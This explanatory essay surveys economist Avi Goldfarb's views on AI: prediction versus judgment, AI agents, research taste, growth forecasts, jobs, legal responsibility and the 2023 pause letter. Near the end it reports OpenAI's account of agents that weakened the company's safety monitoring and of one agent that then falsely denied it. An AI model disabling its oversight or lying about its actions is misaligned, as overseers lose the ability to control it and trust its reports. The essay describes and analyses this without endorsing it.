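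Benzell said this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb replied that the man knows which decisions his colleagues want to keep, who could resist a change, and who would be miserable but unable to resist. He admitted an AI could do this in principle but thought that was a long way off. Most of this is information about people, so it is prediction under Goldfarb's own definition, while deciding how much the colleagues' unhappiness should count is judgment.

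In 2025 Goldfarb said governments did not need to choose the values in AI models as long as competition remained strong. A business could buy a model that put truthfulness first, and somebody else could buy one that made them feel good. By May 2026 he was also saying that, in the extreme case, a few model builders would have extraordinary power because AI spreads their judgment so widely. Bryan pointed out that the main models hardly adapt to individual users beyond storing some notes about them. So customers can choose among a few sets of values but have less scope to specify their own.

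### What to let an agent do

Huiyu Li, who hosted the 2025 talk, asked how AI agents fit into the theory. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions for its user, such as planning and booking a holiday. Goldfarb said it too fills in missing information: where the user wants to go, which flight and hotel would suit them, and what route to take. It predicts these from what it knows about the user and other people's choices. The agent may recommend Florida to somebody who would prefer San Diego, so the user has to decide which choices to approve personally. Goldfarb would approve an expensive holiday himself and leave cheap purchases to the agent.

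His rule is another version of the umbrella problem. Suppose an agent chooses badly 10% of the time, a bad choice wastes the whole price, and checking takes $5 worth of the user's time. Letting the agent book a $3,000 holiday unchecked loses $300 on average, so the user should check. On a $20 purchase the average loss is $2, which is less than the cost of checking, so the user should let the agent buy it unchecked.

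Goldfarb treated the holiday as one recommendation, but an agent can go wrong at any step of a long task. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The user therefore has to decide when to check as well as whether to. Goldfarb said in 2026 that people still needed to tell their agents what they wanted and check on them occasionally.

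### Can prediction absorb judgment?

Benzell asked whether better models would take over more and more judgment until AI did everything, or whether people would keep moving up to higher-level decisions. Goldfarb accepted that, with enough data, a machine can learn to predict judgment. He said the economist Andrea Prat had made this point in a comment on the model behind *Prediction Machines*, and Goldfarb had said something similar in Trento in 2018. He again gave reasons why machines might not take over all judgment. There may never be enough data about some judgments, and people's tastes change. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so the machine needs a model of cause and effect.

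Fradkin objected that humans have this last problem too. Goldfarb agreed, and said he suspected that language models were building some kind of model of the world from the text they learn from. This was a substantial concession, because he had said in Trento that machines fail at cause and effect unless someone can run experiments or simulations.

In Goldfarb's view, people still have a role because machines meant to serve them need them to know what they want. He called this the limit and thought AI was a long way from it, since people still have to tell an agent its goal and they leave much of any goal unsaid. But the argument assumes that the machines serve human wants. It also leaves people only a small role if a machine can infer those wants from their behaviour, and Goldfarb said he did not know whether it could.

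Benzell then looked for a human skill that was neither prediction nor ordinary judgment. The example was the Hong Kong protests, where people carried umbrellas as a political symbol. A machine that had learned to associate umbrellas with rain might wrongly leave the garden sprinkler off. Goldfarb called that a prediction failure and said the judgment was in deciding whether to pay for a better forecast or run the sprinkler anyway as insurance. Fradkin doubted the example, since a model with internet access could check the weather.

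Benzell took a harder case from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "bleen" things are green until 2029 and blue afterwards. No observation before 2029 can distinguish them from green things, yet people sensibly sort the world into green and blue. Benzell suggested that choosing sensible categories might be a human skill. Goldfarb called this a prediction failure as well, and said judgment applies when someone asks whether the difference matters enough to prepare for.

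These answers are consistent, but they make the theory hard to refute. Goldfarb can explain a machine's failure as bad prediction, and its success at something that looked like judgment as a sign that the judgment has become predictable. In 2017 he defined judgment so broadly that it could include whatever machines could not do. By 2026 prediction had become the broad category instead. The distinction between prediction and judgment still helps people analyse a decision, but they cannot use it alone to work out which decisions will stay human. For that, Goldfarb has to rely on claims that evidence can count against, such as his view that machines are a long way from knowing what people want.

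Research is a good test, because many economists had told Benzell that "taste" would keep scientists in work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of taste, the choice of experiments. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. Each participant described experiments to the same coding agent, read its reports and decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could reach in roughly 17 hours a score that took the expert 40.

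This weakens the idea that choosing experiments is a human skill safe from AI. It weakens Goldfarb's version of judgment less, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem and a scoring rule that defined what mattered. They also chose tasks with quick feedback.

Models do less well when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments. The models' top choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking the experiment the model had written first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published, and the models fell well short of the human communities. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found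 none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

The human standard in these studies is open to question, because an idea that no researcher pursued in 2026 may still be good, and in Kanke's study other models judged the results. Still, the pattern fits Goldfarb's claim that machines do better once somebody has specified the goal. It could also mean that choosing goals is another prediction problem that models have yet to learn.

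### Fast technology, ordinary growth

Near the end of the interview, Fradkin asked Goldfarb for forecasts, using questions from a survey Goldfarb had deliberately not read. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, whether a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress would best describe AI in 2030. Goldfarb split the odds evenly between moderate and rapid, then said he should have left 5 to 10% for slow. The table divides the rest equally between moderate and rapid.

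| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Goldfarb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | half of eight-hour coding tasks, passable stories | 39% | 5–10% |
| Moderate | five-day coding tasks, basic household chores | 47% | about 46% |
| Rapid | outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership; do nearly all physical tasks | 14% | about 46% |

Goldfarb thought the five-day coding task very likely but was sceptical about the robots. He also doubted that AI would match chief executives, because so much of their job is charisma and attracting followers. He described this as "more like an action", not prediction or judgment.

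The measured trend supports his optimism about coding. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the slow scenario, a model completes half of eight-hour coding tasks, so its horizon is about eight hours. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that pace, models would need about nine months, or 2.3 doublings, to go from eight hours to five working days, which is about 40 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress was still fast but was getting harder to measure.

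But a 50% success rate on checkable tasks is a weaker standard than doing five days' work reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

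Goldfarb's growth forecast was much more conventional. He expected the economy to be growing by 2 to 3% a year by 2050, and put himself slightly above the economists' median of 2.5%. Karger and colleagues compare that median with long-run forecasts of about 1.7% from government agencies and private forecasters. Fradkin took Goldfarb to mean that AI would add only half a percentage point to the usual 2%. Goldfarb objected that the usual 2% comes from past innovation, and that without AI, growth might have been zero.

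Someone can give rapid progress nearly even odds and still expect ordinary growth, judging by the surveyed economists' forecasts. In the rapid scenario they expected growth of only 3.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. If we treat their medians as averages, they expected about 2.3% otherwise. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 46% then raises the overall forecast from 2.5% to about 2.9%, which is still within Goldfarb's range.

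The disagreement is therefore over how much growth powerful AI would bring. When Benzell said it was hard to get growth above 3% even with rapid progress, Goldfarb agreed and blamed bottlenecks, the parts of the economy that improve slowly and hold back the rest. Farming became much more productive, but food became so cheap that farming now makes up little of GDP. Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy grow by 10% a year while the rest grows by 1%. Total growth is 2.8%. If falling prices then shrink that fifth to a twentieth, total growth drops to about 1.5%, even though that part still grows by 10%.

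The argument assumes that people won't want much more of something when it becomes cheap. Benzell thought people would keep wanting extra years of life long after they had enough to eat, so health care might not shrink as farming did. Goldfarb said "potentially". When asked to name the biggest bottleneck, he said "we'll find out", so nobody can yet check whether it is easing.

Other economists take the possibility of much faster change more seriously. In July 2026 hundreds of them signed an open letter saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (Associated Press, *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The letter was about what could happen, whereas Goldfarb was giving his best guess. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that AI had already roughly doubled the speed of AI research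 without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this ruled out some economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Davidson thought such a shortage could still come later, and faster AI research does not remove the obstacles in hospitals or schools.

AI could do a lot for people even if economic growth stayed ordinary. Fradkin asked about a cure for cancer that robots could administer cheaply. Goldfarb said it would be wonderful for patients but might add little to GDP, because medicine would become cheap. He doubted that economists had ever properly counted the value of antibiotics or flush toilets.

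## Jobs, responsibility and loss of control: Goldfarb's answers to public fears

Goldfarb gave his most hopeful answer to fears about jobs in his 2023 conversation for UX Magazine. For about 50 years, he said, new technology had mostly favoured well-educated people, who could do the most with computers and the internet. Generative AI might do the opposite, because it is good at things that well-paid people do, such as writing, coding and diagnosis.

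Goldfarb was thinking of people whose weak writing holds back some other skill. A small business owner, for example, has to write to customers. If a chatbot can turn the owner's notes into a clear letter, the owner's other skills become worth more. People who write for a living might be worse off. Goldfarb thought there were far fewer of them, but he and his co-authors had not researched the numbers. He said he deliberately chose the word "hopeful" over "confident".

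Early experiments gave him some support. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes one by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which 453 professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and got higher grades (4.5 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale). The weaker writers gained most. But all the participants had been to college, so they were not the people Goldfarb had in mind. Most handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and those who edited for longer did not get better grades. That is good news for a shop owner, who earns money from something else, but worrying for an employee whose job is to write such documents.

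### The doctor and the nurse

Some economists want to steer AI towards augmentation, which makes people better at their work, and away from automation, which does the work in their place. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in his essay "The Turing Trap" that engineers can choose which kind to build. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) wrote in *Rebalancing AI* that AI has to complement workers for the gains to be widely shared, and that past automation did not reliably raise wages.

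Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued in *Do we want less automation?* that automation and augmentation are not opposites, because automating one person's task can augment somebody else. On Justified Posteriors in May 2026, Goldfarb gave the example of a doctor, whose pay rests largely on ten years of education in diagnosis and treatment. If a machine did that part well, someone with two to four years of training who was better at calming patients could do much of the job. Computers and the internet, by contrast, augmented people who were good at abstract thinking and already doing well, and inequality rose.

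So a government that favoured augmentation could still make inequality worse. Goldfarb admitted that the good outcome in medicine "could" happen but had not happened yet. Besides the technology, it also requires the law to let nurses diagnose, and doctors have as much reason to resist as the underwriters in his insurance example.

Fradkin, one of the hosts, thought steering AI had "a whiff of central planning". He argued that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will automate and which will augment, so a government cannot sensibly tax one kind and spare the other. Goldfarb said he had been assuming people could tell them apart, and agreed that it was very hard. He thought the more plausible proposal was to tax capital more heavily relative to labour, which would not require choosing between technologies. Fradkin replied that this was a blunt tool, since much capital has nothing to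 do with automation. Benzell added that a fully automated business could move to wherever taxes were lowest. Goldfarb did not take a firm position.

Goldfarb's best example of a machine automating the skilled part of a job is taxi driving, where apps gave other people the drivers' knowledge of routes. Many more people now drive for a living, including some who had struggled to find other jobs, but each driver earns less. Suppose a city had 1,000 drivers earning $30 an hour and now has 3,000 earning $20. Drivers as a group earn twice as much, but the original 1,000 have lost a third of their pay. Nurses could face a milder version of this if a diagnosis machine made their new role easy to enter.

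*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes the same divide among clerks. Computers took over routine tasks from both inventory clerks and accounting clerks. Inventory work became easier to enter and worse paid, while accounting clerks became fewer and better paid. Goldfarb's explanation is that when a machine takes over a job's rare skill, more people can do the remaining work and wages probably fall. When it takes over the common skills, fewer people stay in the job and they probably earn more.

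### The O-ring argument

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, January 2026) gives a reason why automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which one bad step ruins the rest. Gans and Goldfarb applied the idea to the tasks within one person's job, which gives the step 132 argument a formal basis.

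In a toy example with invented numbers, a job has two tasks, and output is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. The quality of each task equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. A machine can do either task at a quality of 0.6, and a full unit of output sells for $200,000.

| Who does the work | Quality of the two tasks | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker does both | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | $50,000 |
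| Machine does one, worker does the other | 0.6 × 1.0 | 0.60 | $120,000 |
| Machine does both | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 | $72,000 |

When the worker splits the day between two tasks, the machine is better at both. Once the machine takes over one, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach 1.0, so the machine would have to beat 1.0 to do that task better. This matches the paper's model as Imas describes it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, where output rises in this case as long as the machine's quality is above 0.25, half of what the worker used to achieve on the task.

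But the full model also includes the cost of the machine, and a firm cares about profit as well as quality. Keeping the worker produces $48,000 more output than using a second machine. If the worker costs over $48,000 more than that machine, the firm earns more by replacing the worker, even though the machine is worse at the task. When no machine can do the second task, the firm would lose the whole $120,000 without the worker, so pay can rise a lot. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

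Jobs also depend on how much customers want to buy. In the example, 42 workers with machines can produce what 100 workers produced without them. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers buy 2.4 times as much.

Benzell questioned whether workers can improve by concentrating on fewer tasks. A basketball player needs to be tall and agile, and a machine that supplied the height would not make the player more agile. In the toy example, if the worker could never get above 0.5 on the second task, output would rise only to 0.3 and the machine would have to beat only 0.5. Goldfarb answered that machines take over tasks, not skills, and that a doctor relieved of diagnosis would spend more time with patients, but he conceded that today's doctors might not be the best people for that work. He also said there was no good data yet on how strongly the tasks within a job depend on each other.

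Gans and Goldfarb argue that when the tasks in a job depend on each other, the usual "exposure" scores, which add up the tasks AI could do in each occupation, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Imas is less optimistic about jobs with only a few main tasks. A firm that automates one task of 20 still needs the worker for the other 19, but a haulage company that automates driving saves most of the driver's wage, so it has a strong reason to invest in that automation.

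The argument also requires that people still do some task better or more cheaply than machines. In a simple model in Autor's lecture slides, the value of labour grows with the economy until no such task remains. After that, labour is worth only as much as the computing power needed to do the same work. Goldfarb gave nearly even odds to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which far fewer jobs would have the human bottleneck that his argument relies on.

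Data on young workers support the argument only in part. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Gans and Goldfarb would expect the lack of widespread displacement. The gap among the young suggests that exposure scores still measure something important, although it could have other causes. Beginners often get the routine tasks, so they may have no harder work to focus on when a machine takes those over. This also complicates the hope of 2023, because a tool that helps an inexperienced worker do better can also give the employer less reason to hire one.

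In San Francisco in June 2025, Goldfarb was asked what policymakers should do, and he said it was not obvious that they needed new tools. He said they should make sure that income support, health care and education could cope if, for example, AI suddenly automated auditing and thousands of auditors needed new work. That would help people who lose a job more than those who never get a first one, since unemployment insurance usually depends on having worked.

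### Who is responsible?

Goldfarb also objected to talk of machines making decisions. On the Technology Policy Institute podcast of 31 October 2022, he said that machines predict, while people choose which predictions to make and what to do with them. AI can change who makes a decision, and when and where, but some person or team is still responsible. He thought lawmakers should first work out who that is. They could then choose between incentives, criminal law and civil damages.

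Goldfarb used the example of a news story that Amazon was automatically firing warehouse workers. He said the story was largely untrue but accepted it for the sake of argument. If software scores every worker each day and emails a dismissal to anyone below a threshold, someone at headquarters still chose the measure and the threshold, because they did not trust the warehouse managers to decide. Blaming "the algorithm" would hide that person's choice and the power the software let them take from managers all over the world.

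Many proposed laws would require companies to explain what their algorithms do. Goldfarb called explanations "largely a fiction" if they must be given in real time for every case. A model may have thousands of parameters, but an explanation will mention only two or three factors. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who was refused credit after missing six card payments, but it is least reliable in unusual cases, where people may most want one. For algorithms in medicine, he preferred the standard used for new drugs, which must be shown to work. Nearly every drug in late-stage trials has a plausible reason to work, but many fail.

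He was more positive about explanations after the fact. If a company has to keep its algorithm, an investigator can rerun it to test a suspicion. Suppose a bank's algorithm approves 600 of 1,000 loan applications from men, but only 540 when the investigator changes the applicants' recorded sex to female. The difference is evidence of discrimination. Finding no difference would not clear the bank, though, because the algorithm might use something more common among women, such as a career break.

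Goldfarb thought machines could reduce discrimination even though they learn it from people. He said in 2023 that humans are extremely biased and "not really auditable", whereas the owner of a biased machine can find the bias and reduce it. But the owner has to want to, and a bank that profits from a biased model may not look. Goldfarb's starting point, a legal duty on a named person, would give the bank a reason to look.

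He did not oppose regulation in general, and he wanted AI rules that kept people safe and also made them willing to use AI. Early passengers found elevators terrifying, for example, and inspections are part of the reason people now step into them without thinking.

Goldfarb limited all this to the prediction tools of 2022 and perhaps the next ten years or more. He said that machines that could do almost everything people do would need "different economics", which he had not thought deeply about. Today's agents fall somewhere in between. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases in October 2026 in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

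In the warehouse story, somebody at headquarters chose the threshold and wanted the result, whereas at OpenAI, as far as the company's account shows, nobody chose to weaken the monitoring. Goldfarb's rule can still apply, because the law often holds people liable for harm they did not intend, as it does with the owner of a dangerous dog. But the rule leaves open whether the responsible person is the one who gave the instruction, the team that trained the model or the manager who gave the agent its access. Explaining what happened afterward was also harder than Goldfarb had expected. OpenAI hypothesized that the agents were simply too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

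Goldfarb still held in May 2026 that a human or group of humans remains responsible when a model goes wrong, and that it is not enough to say "the AI did it". He added that the question becomes "quite nuanced" for models that keep learning after their release.

### Four questions from the pause letter

In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Goldfarb examined its concerns in a journal article, *Pause artificial intelligence research?* (2024), and again in San Francisco in June 2025, where he told the audience that the letter had asked people to stop doing AI research. That overstates the request. In a passage that Gans (2024) quotes, the signatories said they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general, only a step back from the race to build ever-larger and less predictable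 models.

The letter contains four questions, each clearly meant to be answered "no". One is whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Goldfarb said that economists have no good model of what such control means, so he had little to say about it. His answer reflects a gap in economics and is not evidence that the risk is large or small.

Another question is whether we should build nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us. Goldfarb said it depends on what they do, because machines that invent things could make people much richer and healthier. He cited the economist Charles Jones, who used standard economic models to ask how much risk to human existence would be worth accepting for those benefits. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Longer lives change the result, because extra years don't lose value in the same way.

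An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person values their current life at 10. If AI made them ten times richer, the value would rise only to 12, because they already have most of what they want. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below about 17%, since an 83% chance of 12 is worth about 10. If AI doubled their healthy years instead, the value would be 20, and they would accept a risk of up to 50%.

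Goldfarb acknowledged that Jones takes these models "in some sense too seriously". The calculation above also covers only one person's life. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept less risk, because those people would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from waiting a few years for safer AI. The people who build AI would also be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else.

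Whether waiting makes sense also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, Gans has argued that slowing AI makes little sense when people can learn about its harms only by using it. This argument is strongest when they can later withdraw the AI or fix the problem. A hospital can stop using a bad diagnosis tool, but no one would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Gans's case against slowing down is therefore much stronger for the letter's question about jobs than for its questions about control and replacement.

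Goldfarb saw no benefit in a flood of fake images used as propaganda, but he expected people to adapt by no longer trusting images at all. Blackmail would then become harder because nobody would believe the pictures, and banks would stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. He thought society could bear these drawbacks. But if nobody trusts images, honest people lose a way to prove what happened, and a politician caught on video can call the recording fake. Goldfarb also mentioned work by Daron Acemoglu and James Siderius on people's tendency to believe what suits them, which could increase polarisation. If they are right, many people will continue to trust fake images that support their views.

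He thought economists had most to say about whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". He said that in introductory economics, people work to be paid and would prefer more leisure. His example of why a job isn't enough was the film *The Matrix*, in which everyone has one for life as a battery. He also expected new jobs to appear in the parts of the economy where productivity grows slowly, just as jobs had moved from farms to factories and later to hospitals and schools. He hoped that people with more leisure would find meaning outside work, but said economists could not tell them whether they would.

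For most people, though, a job is how they get paid. If AI did most of the work, the income would go to the owners of the machines unless governments shared it out. Goldfarb acknowledged to the San Francisco audience that the long-run case for optimism about jobs did not mean income would be distributed fairly.

Goldfarb preferred to let competition, rather than governments, determine the values in AI models, because he saw no obvious way to choose one set for everyone. His consulting clients have included Microsoft, Meta, and the US and Canadian competition authorities, according to the disclosures published with Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring paper.

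Competition works well for values that affect only the customer, such as whether a chatbot is blunt or comforting. It works less well when an agent can harm someone who did not choose it, because the buyer has less reason to pay for that person's safety. Goldfarb's elevator example suggests combining competition with inspection, so that building owners compete over how pleasant their elevators are while inspectors check the cables in all of them.
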